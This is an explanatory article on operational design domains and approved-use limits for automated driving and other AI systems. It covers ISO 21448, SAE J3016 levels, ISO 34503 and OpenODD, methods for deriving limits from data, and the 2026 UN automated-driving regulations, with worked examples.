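# Operational design domains, approved-use limits and ISO 21448 in AI safety

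## Why a safety claim for an AI system needs stated operating conditions

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. For a car, these include the type of road, the weather, the light and the speed. An approved use is the set of purposes, users and conditions for which a regulator, manufacturer or operator permits a system's use. Together they make up the system's operating limits. The vocabulary of ODDs developed around automated driving, as did ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. Developers and regulators face much the same problem with AI systems unrelated to driving.

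A lane-keeping system finds the painted lines in a camera image and steers the car between them. Such a system might stay in its lane throughout a million kilometres of testing on dry motorways, then steer towards the ditch when an owner uses it on a country road where fresh snow hides the lines. The test results support a safety claim only for conditions like those tested, so the claim needs to state them.

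Snow can make a lane detector much less accurate. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) tested three published detectors on simulated images of German rural roads in summer and under three depths of snow. It scored each detector from 0 to 1, counting a detection as correct if it fell within five pixels of the true line. Two of the detectors scored 0.92 in summer, but in heavy snow their baseline versions, whose training apparently included no snow, scored 0.04. The third fell from 0.82 to 0.62. After snowy images were added to the training data, the first two scored between 0.74 and 0.85, though their accuracy in three dimensions stayed below 0.3, compared with more than 0.9 in summer.

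Those images were simulated, but tests on real roads have also given poor results. *Tire Track Identification* (Goberville, Kadav and Asher, 2022) reports that a leading commercial vision system, tested around Kalamazoo, Michigan, in the winter of 2020–21, detected lanes with high confidence in under 1% of frames. The paper attributes this to algorithms designed for clear weather. The test is now almost six years old, and a current product may well do better.

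The claim "the lane-keeping system is safe" is incomplete unless it states the operating conditions. The system may be safe on dry motorways, but it is not safe on snow-covered country roads. The claim needs conditions just as "Anna is taller" needs someone to compare her with.

People often make safety claims without stating the conditions, and this usually causes no trouble. For example, an examiner who passes a learner on a dry afternoon usually licenses that person to drive in snow as well. This mostly works because people have long experience of how human skill carries over from one road to another, so they can fill in the missing conditions. They have no comparable experience with a detector whose score can drop from 0.92 to 0.04 when snow covers the road.

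Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for engineers who have to argue that an automated vehicle is safe, advises them to write down the vehicle's operating limits, whether these come from the sensors (a camera may work badly in low, bright sun) or from the vehicle itself (stopping distances grow on ice). The developer must then show that the vehicle drives safely inside the limits, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing control back to a driver or by performing a manoeuvre of its own. A million kilometres on dry roads within the limits are evidence only for the first of these.

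### Hazard, harm and risk

In vehicle safety standards, harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this definition leaves out damage to property, which ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide for writers of safety standards, includes. Under the vehicle definition, a chatbot that loses its user's savings has not caused harm.

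A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car drifting towards the oncoming lane. ISO (2022) narrows this to sources of harm that arise from "hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". Putze and colleagues object that the standard never defines hazardous behaviour and recommend the plain definition instead.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, and then to add up over the conditions *c* in which the system operates:

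R = Σ p(c) × h(c) × s(c)

Here p(c) is the share of driving done in condition *c*, h(c) the chance of harm per kilometre in that condition, and s(c) the severity of the harm. As an invented example, suppose a lane-keeping system injures someone once in ten million kilometres on dry motorways and once in ten thousand on snow, with equally severe injuries. An owner who does 1% of their driving on snow and the rest on dry motorways then faces about eleven times the risk of one who drives only on dry motorways. If the snow share is 20%, the same car carries about two hundred times the risk. A risk figure for the system is therefore meaningless without p(c), and testing on dry motorways estimates h(c) for only that condition.

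Operating conditions also affect how much risk is acceptable. ISO calls a risk unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in a certain context, so the same level of risk might be acceptable on a fenced test track but not outside a school.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes it as the most widely used way of showing that a system meets its safety requirements. Whoever writes the case describes the system, its use and its environment, works out how each component could contribute to a hazard, and sets requirements for that component. The case must be approved before deployment and maintained for as long as the system runs. If the stated environment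 is "dry motorways", a snowy country road falls outside the argument without refuting it, and an owner driving there has no safety argument to rely on.

### Who drives, and who watches the limits

The importance of the missing argument depends on who is supposed to notice. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016, contains the six-level scale usually used to describe how driving is divided between person and machine. "Fallback" in the table means the response when the system fails or leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Either somebody takes over the driving, or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

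| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD | Who keeps the system inside its ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 2. Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
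| 3. Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited | System |
| 4. High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited | System |
| 5. Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Not applicable |

A lane-keeping system that steers continuously is at Level 1, or at Level 2 if it also controls the speed. At these levels the driver decides whether the snow is too deep for the system. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software, together called an automated driving system (ADS), perform the whole driving task while engaged. A Level 3 or Level 4 system must detect the limits of its ODD and must not operate outside them. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the feature can use a digital map or follow the car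 in front. If they stay hidden for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

A driving system's level alone is a poor measure of its capability. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, since nothing can wander onto the track and the weather hardly matters. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International therefore holds that an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 needs both its level and its operational design domain (ODD). Manufacturers also assign the levels themselves, as a statement of design intent that no set of tests could conclusively verify.

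Even Level 5, the strongest claim on the scale, has operating conditions. "Unlimited" in the table means anywhere in the system's region of the world that a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, so white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice may still stop the system.

### Learned components and the open world

An engineer who writes conventional software can, at least in principle, state what the program should do for each kind of input and then check that it does so. Developers of a lane detector instead collect images, mark the lines in them, and adjust a model until its output matches the marks. The model's behaviour comes from the data, so the data largely serve as its specification. Anything missing from the data is therefore missing from the specification too, and no document shows the omission.

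Gamerdinger and colleagues found that the datasets commonly used for lane detection, including TuSimple and CULane, have no snow-covered roads, and that others have at most a few images of falling snow. A developer who trained on them would have left snow out without deciding to. Conventional specifications have gaps too. ISO gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put the sign in the specification. But a reader can check a written specification for the sign, and it is much harder to work out the requirements implied by a few hundred thousand images.

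A model's training distribution is the mix of inputs from which its training examples come. Developers often assume that the training data, the test data and the data in service all come from the same distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. If it holds, a test score is a fair estimate of performance on the road. It does not hold in an open world, where new kinds of input appear and familiar kinds appear in new proportions, so a score of 0.92 on summer images estimates performance only on summer images.

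Writing down an operational design domain (ODD) helps with this, but the ODD is not the same as the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues treat a learned model as an approximation of the ODD, with gaps where the data were thin or the training failed. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign that appears in a handful of training images is inside it, even though the model may never have learned that sign. An out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data, can therefore be inside or outside the ODD.

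An open-world gap remains between the conditions that people foresaw and tested and those that the system meets in use. Snow is an easy part of the gap to address, because once someone thinks of it, a manufacturer can train the system for it or exclude it. Putze and colleagues use a less obvious case, a sheet of ice that slides off the roof of a lorry ahead. That can happen on a dry motorway, well within limits drawn up with snow in mind. Narrow limits shrink the gap, as the airport shuttle shows, but the people who set them can only exclude conditions they have thought of.

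### How the ideas developed

SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued J3016 in January 2014. That version did not include the operational design domain (ODD). It used the term "driving mode", which SAE International now advises against as imprecise because it omits many relevant conditions. By September 2016, the revised J3016 (SAE International, 2016) described "ODD exit" as an event that calls for fallback. SAE International and ISO produced the 2021 edition together.

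Work on ISO 21448 also began in 2016. Car makers already had ISO 26262, a standard for electrical and electronic faults, but it assumes that a system working as intended is safe. The lane detector in the snow works exactly as its developers built it, so a search for hardware or software faults would find none. ISO 21448 covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and ISO notes that their causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO released a publicly available specification in 2019 and the full standard in June 2022, which widened the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on monitoring after release.

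Regulators soon began using ISO 21448. Putze and colleagues report that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in the standard, and that German rules accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. In October 2025 ISO marked the standard for revision. Developers of automated trains, ships and farm robots also use the term ODD, as does the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in its guidance on machine learning.

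### Design, permission and performance

People who argue about operating limits often fail to distinguish between what a system's makers designed it for, what someone allows it to do, and what it can do well.

The ODD defines only the conditions a system is designed for. SAE International notes that revenue and risk management can shape this decision as well as technology. A manufacturer may leave out country roads because few customers would pay for the feature there, even though the detector works well on them. An ODD can also include conditions the system handles badly. If nobody thought to mention low sun in the ODD, a car can drive badly because low sun dazzles its camera and still be inside its ODD.

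A government can forbid hands-off driving on a motorway even if the system's operational design domain (ODD) includes it, so a use the system was designed for may still not be permitted. The controls may also allow a use that is not permitted. ISO counts a driver who activates an automated system outside the ODD in the user manual as misusing it, whether or not the car has a way of preventing this. General-purpose language models make it easier to confuse what a system can do with what it was designed or approved to do, since a model will answer a medical question, possibly well, even if nobody designed or approved it for medicine.

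A performance measurement applies to the conditions in which it was made. Gamerdinger and colleagues changed what their detectors could do by adding snow to the training data. A manufacturer that did the same would still have to decide whether to include snow in the car's operational design domain, and a regulator would still have to decide whether to allow the car to drive in snow.

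## The operational design domain and how one is written

A manufacturer that leaves snow out of a car's operational design domain (ODD) has to write that decision down so that engineers, regulators and perhaps the car's own software can apply it. The two standards people usually cite for the term define it slightly differently.

In J3016, SAE International defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The definition gives examples of these conditions, including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, traces the wording to a 2016 US Department of Transportation definition.

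ISO 21448 defines the ODD more briefly, as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". A note to the definition explains that "designed" means "specified", so if a camera works at −20 °C but the specification stops at −5 °C, the ODD stops at −5 °C too.

Another note adds the system's own state to the ODD, including the vehicle's speed, its computing capabilities and what its sensors can perceive. A car can therefore leave its ODD on a dry, empty motorway if mud covers a sensor.

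ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503, is a standard on how to write an ODD. It includes the vehicle's speed in the ODD but covers other internal aspects in an annex, under the name "operational design conditions". Its introduction describes the ODD as the conditions in which a system can drive safely, which is a claim about performance, not design. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, says that ambiguous definitions have caused numerous misunderstandings, and proposes a formal definition. For a safety argument, it is probably most useful to read the ODD as the conditions specified for the system, because anyone with the document can check what was specified.

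### What an ODD is not

People often say "ODD" when they mean one of several related terms for the world or part of it. A robotaxi in Las Vegas illustrates the differences. Its designers might plan for dry weather and light rain, but it occasionally snows there (Koopman, 2020, *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)*).

| Term | What it describes | In Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Conditions in the system's specification | Dry weather and light rain |
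| Target operational domain | Conditions in the place where the system will work | The city's weather and traffic, including the occasional snow |
| Current operational domain | Conditions around the vehicle now | Snow falling at seven this morning |
| Scenario | A sequence of events, including what road users do | A pedestrian slips on a crossing as the taxi approaches |
| Geofence | A boundary on a map | The city limits |

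On the morning of the snow, the taxi is still in its target domain, the territory where its operator deployed it, but outside its ODD. ISO 34503 is inconsistent about which of the two should be larger. It says the target domain will often contain more than the ODD, then a few lines later says the ODD is expected to contain the whole target domain. An operator should want the latter, although the former is what usually happens. Where the target domain does contain more, ISO calls for measures to deal with the excess risk.

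A scenario adds behaviour to the conditions. "A motorway in light rain, with lorries" could be part of an ODD, and it becomes a scenario when a lorry changes lane without signalling. An ODD can contain any number of scenarios, and testers also need some from outside it, to check that the system does not start there.

A geofence is easy to draw and easy for software to check, but used alone as an ODD it can include conditions the manufacturer may not have intended. Under ISO 34503, an ODD that includes a zone includes everything inside it except what the author explicitly excludes. A circle around the centre of Pittsburgh could take in Canton Avenue, a partly cobbled street that Koopman describes as unofficially the steepest in the world, where cars sometimes slide backwards in winter. If a manufacturer writes only "within the city limits", its ODD includes that street in winter.

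According to ASAM, a standards association of car makers, suppliers and software firms, a feature has a single ODD, which may include both day and night. A car with several features can have several ODDs. People also speak of one feature as having several ODDs, such as one for day and one for night, but ASAM considers this a mistake.

### The ISO 34503 taxonomy

ISO 34503 supplies a common list of attributes, in three groups:

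- **Scenery** covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions, signs and special zones. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery, because its state changes but its location does not.
- **Environmental conditions** cover weather, particles in the air, light and, less obviously, connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** cover other road users and the vehicle itself.

Each group divides further. The drivable area, for instance, covers type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. Lane markings may be clear, blurred, temporary or absent, and the road edge may be a line, a grass shoulder or a snowbank.

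An author can stop at any level of this hierarchy, but a broad attribute includes everything beneath it. An ODD that lists "rainfall" includes cloudbursts. If the system can handle only light rain, the author has to go down a level and write "below 2.5 mm/h". ISO also requires an objective measurement for every attribute, so "good weather" is not acceptable.

Engineers have to judge how much detail an ODD needs. Hawkins describes a scheme that divides atmospheric conditions down to types of cloud cover, and advises engineers to consider carefully whether they need that much detail. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, recommends starting with the road network, then describing its fixed infrastructure, then listing constraints within it, and finally writing a narrative. AVSC also warns that no outside party can discover a vehicle's complete ODD by testing the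 vehicle, so manufacturers have to describe the ODD well enough for regulators and road operators to use.

The taxonomy developed from PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 2020. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) revises it into a guide to using the ISO standard, with more examples.

### Permissive and restrictive definitions

An author also has to decide whether conditions that the ODD does not mention are inside or outside it. A permissive ODD includes them unless a rule excludes them, while a restrictive ODD excludes them unless a rule includes them. ASAM's concept paper for its OpenODD format gives the example of a blank ODD, which allows everything in the taxonomy in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode.

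A permissive ODD is shorter, but it implies that the system can handle any condition it leaves out. ASAM gives the example of a permissive ODD that omits lane width, which implies that the system can drive in a lane 1.5 m wide, narrower than most cars. In a restrictive ODD, the same omission causes a loss of service, which is usually the less serious mistake. Restrictive ODDs can also be tedious to write, since the writer has to specify wind, temperature and dozens of other attributes before the car may drive at all. One of ASAM's trial syntaxes addresses this by giving a default value to every attribute the writer leaves out.

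ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025. The standard lets people write an ODD as YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), as a spreadsheet, or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and convert between these forms. A program can use a machine-readable ODD to check whether a recorded drive stayed inside the limits, or to list the test scenarios that a new version has added. These uses need a binary boundary, and the concept paper requires the language to place every situation either inside or outside the ODD, including those a person would call uncertain.

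### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer is writing a restrictive ODD for a Level 3 motorway system. The limits are invented, except for the light rain threshold, which comes from ISO 34503.

| Attribute | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|
| Road | Motorway with separate carriageways, excluding slip roads and roadworks |
| Lane markings | Clear on both sides of the lane |
| Rain | Below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over the last two minutes |
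| Visibility | At least 150 m |
| Speed | Up to 110 km/h without rain, up to 80 km/h with any rain |
| Anything else in the taxonomy | Default values only (no snow, no strong wind, and so on) |

The speed entry depends on the rain entry. ISO 34503 has a similar example, in which a system may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. In one of the trial syntaxes in ASAM's concept paper, the manufacturer could write the rule roughly like this:

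```
DETERMINE light_rain WHEN (rain_rate > 0 mm/hr) AND (rain_rate < 2.5 mm/hr)
UNSUITABLE motorway WHEN light_rain AND (speed > 80 km/h)
```

Here is how the ODD classifies seven situations, all on a motorway with clear markings:

| Situation | Speed (km/h) | Average rain (mm/h) | Visibility (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry afternoon | 105 | 0 | 2,000 | Inside |
| Steady light rain | 95 | 1.5 | 800 | Outside (too fast for rain) |
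| The same rain, slower | 75 | 1.5 | 800 | Inside |
| Light snow | 60 | 0 | 500 | Outside (snow not included) |
| Fog bank | 70 | 0 | 90 | Outside (visibility) |
| Cloudburst, after 30 seconds | 75 | 1.5 | 400 | Inside, for now |
| Mist after rain | 110 | 0 | 155 | Inside |

In a permissive ODD with the same explicit limits, the light snow would have been inside.

The cloudburst is a borderline case because of the averaging rule. Rain is falling at 6 mm/h, far above the limit, but it has fallen for only 30 of the last 120 seconds, so the average is 1.5 mm/h. If the rain continues at this rate, the average will reach the 2.5 mm/h limit 50 seconds after the rain began, and the car will leave its ODD. Without averaging, the car would leave at once, and on a showery day it might hand control back and forth every few minutes. ISO 34503 allows manufacturers to add such time qualifiers, and gives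 up to two minutes of heavy rain as an example. The drawback is that the car drives for 50 seconds in rain that the ODD's author did not think the system could handle indefinitely.

The mist is borderline for a worse reason. The rain has stopped, so the ODD allows 110 km/h, but the road is still wet. A car's stopping distance is roughly

d = v × t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. Assume a delay of one second, and a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 3.5 m/s² on a wet one. At 110 km/h the car needs about 97 m to stop in the dry and 164 m in the wet. It can see 155 m. The car is inside its ODD and cannot stop for a stationary obstacle that it sees at the edge of the mist.

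The original rule uses rain as a stand-in for a wet road, but a road can stay wet after the rain stops. Replacing "with any rain" with "on any wet surface" fixes the rule, since the car needs only about 93 m to stop at 80 km/h. The mistake was avoidable, because ISO 34503 lists the road surface as a separate attribute, but it is hard to see in the original table without working through a case like this.

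### The ODD as a region

An ODD can be pictured as a region of a space that has one axis for each attribute. Each situation is a point in that space. Separate limits on speed, rain and visibility make the region a box, and a rule that links speed to rain cuts a corner off it.

Separate limits tend to fail at the corners, where several conditions reach their limits together. In the misty example, a car travelling at 110 km/h is safe on a wet road with good visibility, because it needs 164 m to stop and can see much further. It is also safe at that speed in mist on a dry road, where it needs 97 m, and at 80 km/h in mist on a wet road. Only the combination of 110 km/h, mist and a wet road is dangerous, so an engineer who checked each limit, or even each pair of limits, could find nothing wrong.

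Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten attributes with four values each (none, light, moderate and heavy rain, for example) give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per test, covering each combination once would take almost two years, and an eleventh attribute would make it eight. There are only 720 pairs of values from different attributes, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Testing pairs is a sensible way to reduce the number of tests, but it does not guarantee catching a hazard that needs three conditions.

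Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, describe an even larger space. They combine the ODD with the objects and events a vehicle meets, its manoeuvres, and its faults and limitations, and argue that developers must either handle each combination or exclude it. They also warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely. A situation that arises once in a million kilometres arises about once a day in a fleet that drives a million kilometres a day.

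### Deriving limits from data

Experts usually draw up an ODD early in development, before there is much evidence about where the limits should be. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a survey of the research, reports few established methods for improving on this practice. Two studies from 2026 derive limits from data, one from records of past operation and the other from tests of a model.

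Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start with a collection of recorded conditions that belong in the ODD. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point, surrounded by a bell-shaped function (a kernel) whose value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − aᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²)

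Here x is the condition to classify, aᵢ is the i-th anchor, k runs over the attributes, and wᵢₖ is the width of the bell along attribute k. The method then combines the values from all the anchors into one score:

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a condition with three nearby anchors that each contribute 0.5 scores 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 and is outside. A fourth such anchor would raise the score to about 0.94 and bring the condition inside.

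The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove near-duplicate records, so that a condition does not gain weight merely because the system met it often.
2. Set the widths from the distances between neighbouring anchors. Anchors in dense areas get wide bells that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated anchors get narrow ones.
3. Compute the score of every known counterexample, meaning a condition that someone has labelled as outside the ODD. If a score is too high, shrink the bell that contributes most to it, and repeat until all the counterexamples score low enough.
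4. Choose the threshold using records held back from the earlier steps, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions, such as 10%.

The resulting region can have holes and dents, so it can leave out gaps in the middle of the data that would fall inside the convex hull, the smallest dent-free shape that encloses all the data. In a test with records from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the team removed one region of conditions and checked how many points from it each method wrongly accepted. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them, and the kernel method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when given the region's points as counterexamples.

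Christensen and colleagues also tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of the collision-avoidance system, for which they already knew the correct ODD. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, with a million test conditions for each. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted belonged to the ODD. But at the threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid conditions, it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% figure applies to conditions distributed like the recorded ones, and the test conditions ranged more widely, including parts of the ODD that the records hardly covered.

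Rejecting valid conditions at least errs on the side of caution. A more serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the method identifies the conditions in which a system has operated, whether or not they are safe. If the motorway system's records contained hundreds of drives at 110 km/h on wet roads in mist, all of which ended safely only by luck, the method would include those conditions in the ODD unless someone supplied counterexamples.

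### A separate limit for each scenario

Testing the system itself avoids that problem. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026, *When and How Severely*) tested Alpamayo R1, an open-weight model from Nvidia, where both work. The model uses camera images to produce a planned path for the car and a written explanation. They ran it on 1,996 real driving clips, both unaltered and with eight kinds of disturbance, including random pixel noise at strengths of 10, 30, 50 and 70.

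They counted a noise level as acceptable if the average error in the path stayed within 15% of the error on clean images. Across all clips, the highest acceptable level was 50. They repeated the calculation for each type of scenario. The last column below covers only the runs in which a disturbance changed the model's explanation. It gives the share of those runs in which the path's distance from the clean path fell in the top two of six bands.

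| Scenario | Clips | Highest acceptable noise | Share with severe deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 7 | 30 | 13.6% |
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |

Leaving aside nudging, which has only seven clips, four of the six scenarios tolerated the strongest noise in the test. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit of 50 is too conservative for those four. They reason that traffic lights and crossing vehicles stand out even in a noisy image, while staying in lane or judging the distance to the car ahead depends on finer detail.

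The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. In 10,000 resamples of the clips, stop signals came out at 70 in only 56% of the samples and intersections in 58%. The share was higher for passing, at 87%, and for right turns, at 97.5%. But there were only 40 right-turn clips, and in those the noise seemed to improve the model's driving, which the paper attributes to the small sample.

The overall limit of 50 also depends on a very small difference in error. Across the 1,558 clips with a scenario label, the average error at a noise level of 70 was 2.214 m, against an allowance of 2.209 m. If the error had been half a centimetre smaller, the overall limit would have been 70, which is too lenient for two scenarios, instead of 50, which is too conservative for four.

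The result on severity looks more reliable. Severe deviations were about four times as common at stop signals as in lane-keeping, and each figure comes from several hundred runs. So the model tolerates more noise at a stop signal, but its failures there are more likely to be severe. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose giving each scenario two entries in the ODD, one for the noise limit and one for the severity of failures beyond it. However, they measure severity only as the distance between two planned paths, which does not show whether the car would have hit anything.

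### Can the list of attributes be complete?

All these methods start from a list of attributes. Koopman and Fratrik published a long one, based on their experience with autonomous vehicle projects. It includes blue stop signs, street festivals, funeral processions, temporary traffic rules for hurricane evacuations, water-filled potholes and insects smashed against a sensor. They call it "almost certainly incomplete". If experienced practitioners cannot complete the list, an ODD might seem to offer false precision.

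The usual reply is that an incomplete list still limits the claim. ISO and ASAM both accept that no taxonomy can cover everything. ASAM asks only that an ODD be complete relative to its taxonomy, so that every attribute in the taxonomy has a definite inside and outside. A reader can then tell what the manufacturer has claimed. If the motorway system crashes in light snow, it was outside its ODD. The manufacturer does have to answer for a crash in the mist after rain, because those conditions are inside the ODD.

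This reply is right about responsibility, but an ODD defined by ten attributes still allows every value of an eleventh that nobody listed. Restrictive writing helps only when the taxonomy has a name for the missing condition. Koopman gives the example of groups of 10 or 20 people running in formation near a military base, which might confuse a system that had never seen them in training. An ODD that includes pedestrians includes those runners, even if its writer never thought of them. A forgotten attribute therefore extends the claim to conditions that the evidence doesn't cover.

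Koopman suggests that an incomplete ODD might be acceptable if the system can always detect when something has forced it outside the ODD. This is demanding, because engineers are unlikely to have built a detector for an attribute they did not think of. He also recommends using failures to improve the ODD's list of attributes. If a car repeatedly misestimates its grip on the road, the fault may lie in its control software, or the ODD may omit cobblestones.

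Koopman and Fratrik intend their list only to keep developers from being surprised by things that others in the industry already know about. They add that developers of a vehicle with a narrow ODD can ignore much of it.

### Aviation, rail and shipping

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses much the same definition as the car industry but, as Christensen and colleagues note, applies it to any AI-based system and to the machine-learning components inside it. For an aircraft, the attributes include altitude, and the links between attributes include how landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

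In rail, the German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025) also defines an ODD for AI systems in general, as Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The team, at the train manufacturer Alstom, gives a non-vehicle example, a model that inspects photographs of welds for defects. Its ODD limits the brightness of the image and allows the part to be rotated by up to 30° either way and to be up to 5 mm out of position. These limits are easier to measure than most of those on a road, and the factory can enforce them by fixing the camera in place. The team also notes that if the incoming images drift away from the training data and the engineers retrain the model, they have to revise the ODD as well, which is slow and expensive.

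Trains stay in service for a long time, so their operating conditions may change. Fraunhofer's *Railway AI Systems* recommends keeping separate descriptions of the conditions that are possible, those the operator expects, and those the system currently supports. Comparing the three descriptions shows where the system needs work.

Ships meet fewer obstacles than cars but have to cope with waves, currents and poor connectivity, according to RoboticLab's *Operational Domains, ODD, and System Context*. A thesis by Huseynzade applied the car industry's concept of an ODD at a maritime company that had a large store of recorded data but no good way to tell what it contained. Describing the data in terms of an ODD showed how varied they were and helped identify conditions in which the system might be lacking.

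## Approved use and who sets its limits

An operational design domain (ODD) is an engineering specification, so the people who design the system write it. An approved use is a permission that a regulator, manufacturer or operator can grant, attach conditions to and withdraw without changing the system.

A system's approved use can be wider or narrower than the conditions in which it works. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The FDA advised against using it on pregnant patients, because the disease can progress very quickly in pregnancy and the software is not intended to assess rapid progression. Using it on a pregnant patient is therefore outside the approval, even if the photograph is sharp and the software reads it correctly. The approval does cover adults with diabetes in general,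 including some whose cataracts or small pupils prevent a photograph clear enough for the software to work.

IDx-DR checks the quality of each photograph and does not give a diagnosis if the quality is too low. A system without this check would give an answer anyway, and the person relying on it would not have broken any rule.

Vehicle law, medical device law and the European Union's AI Act differ in who sets the limits on approved use and whom those limits bind.

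### Automated vehicles: the UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two regulations for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has very similar requirements but also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

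Neither set of rules binds manufacturers by itself yet. Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter expected wait of about a month. The global technical regulation takes effect only through national law. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that a country that decides it cannot adopt the regulation must tell the UN body why in writing.

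Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the January 2026 draft, sets out what a manufacturer must put in its ODD description:

- geographic limits
- the type and condition of the roads, and their speed limits
- weather and light
- other road users and the traffic context.

Apart from the geographic limits, these match the three groups in ISO 34503, but the UN rules do not include a common taxonomy. *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, lists a "consistent Operational Design Domain description" among the items missing from the original versions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group for the second phase first meets on 7 December 2026, has ODD description on its list, and must deliver its draft proposals by January 2029. Until then, two manufacturers may describe the same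 road in terms that an authority cannot easily compare.

Carmakers see less need for this work. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, told NHTSA that ISO 34503 already covers the subject. It also argued that manufacturers have a strong incentive to define their ODDs precisely, since a loose definition gives them more to validate. That is true where an authority demands evidence for everything the ODD includes, but if nobody checks, a vague ODD has little downside for the manufacturer and leaves room to argue after a crash about whether the conditions were within it.

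Approval depends mainly on the safety case, in which the manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, which auditors inspect. The authority can do its own tests, and proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would allow these inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

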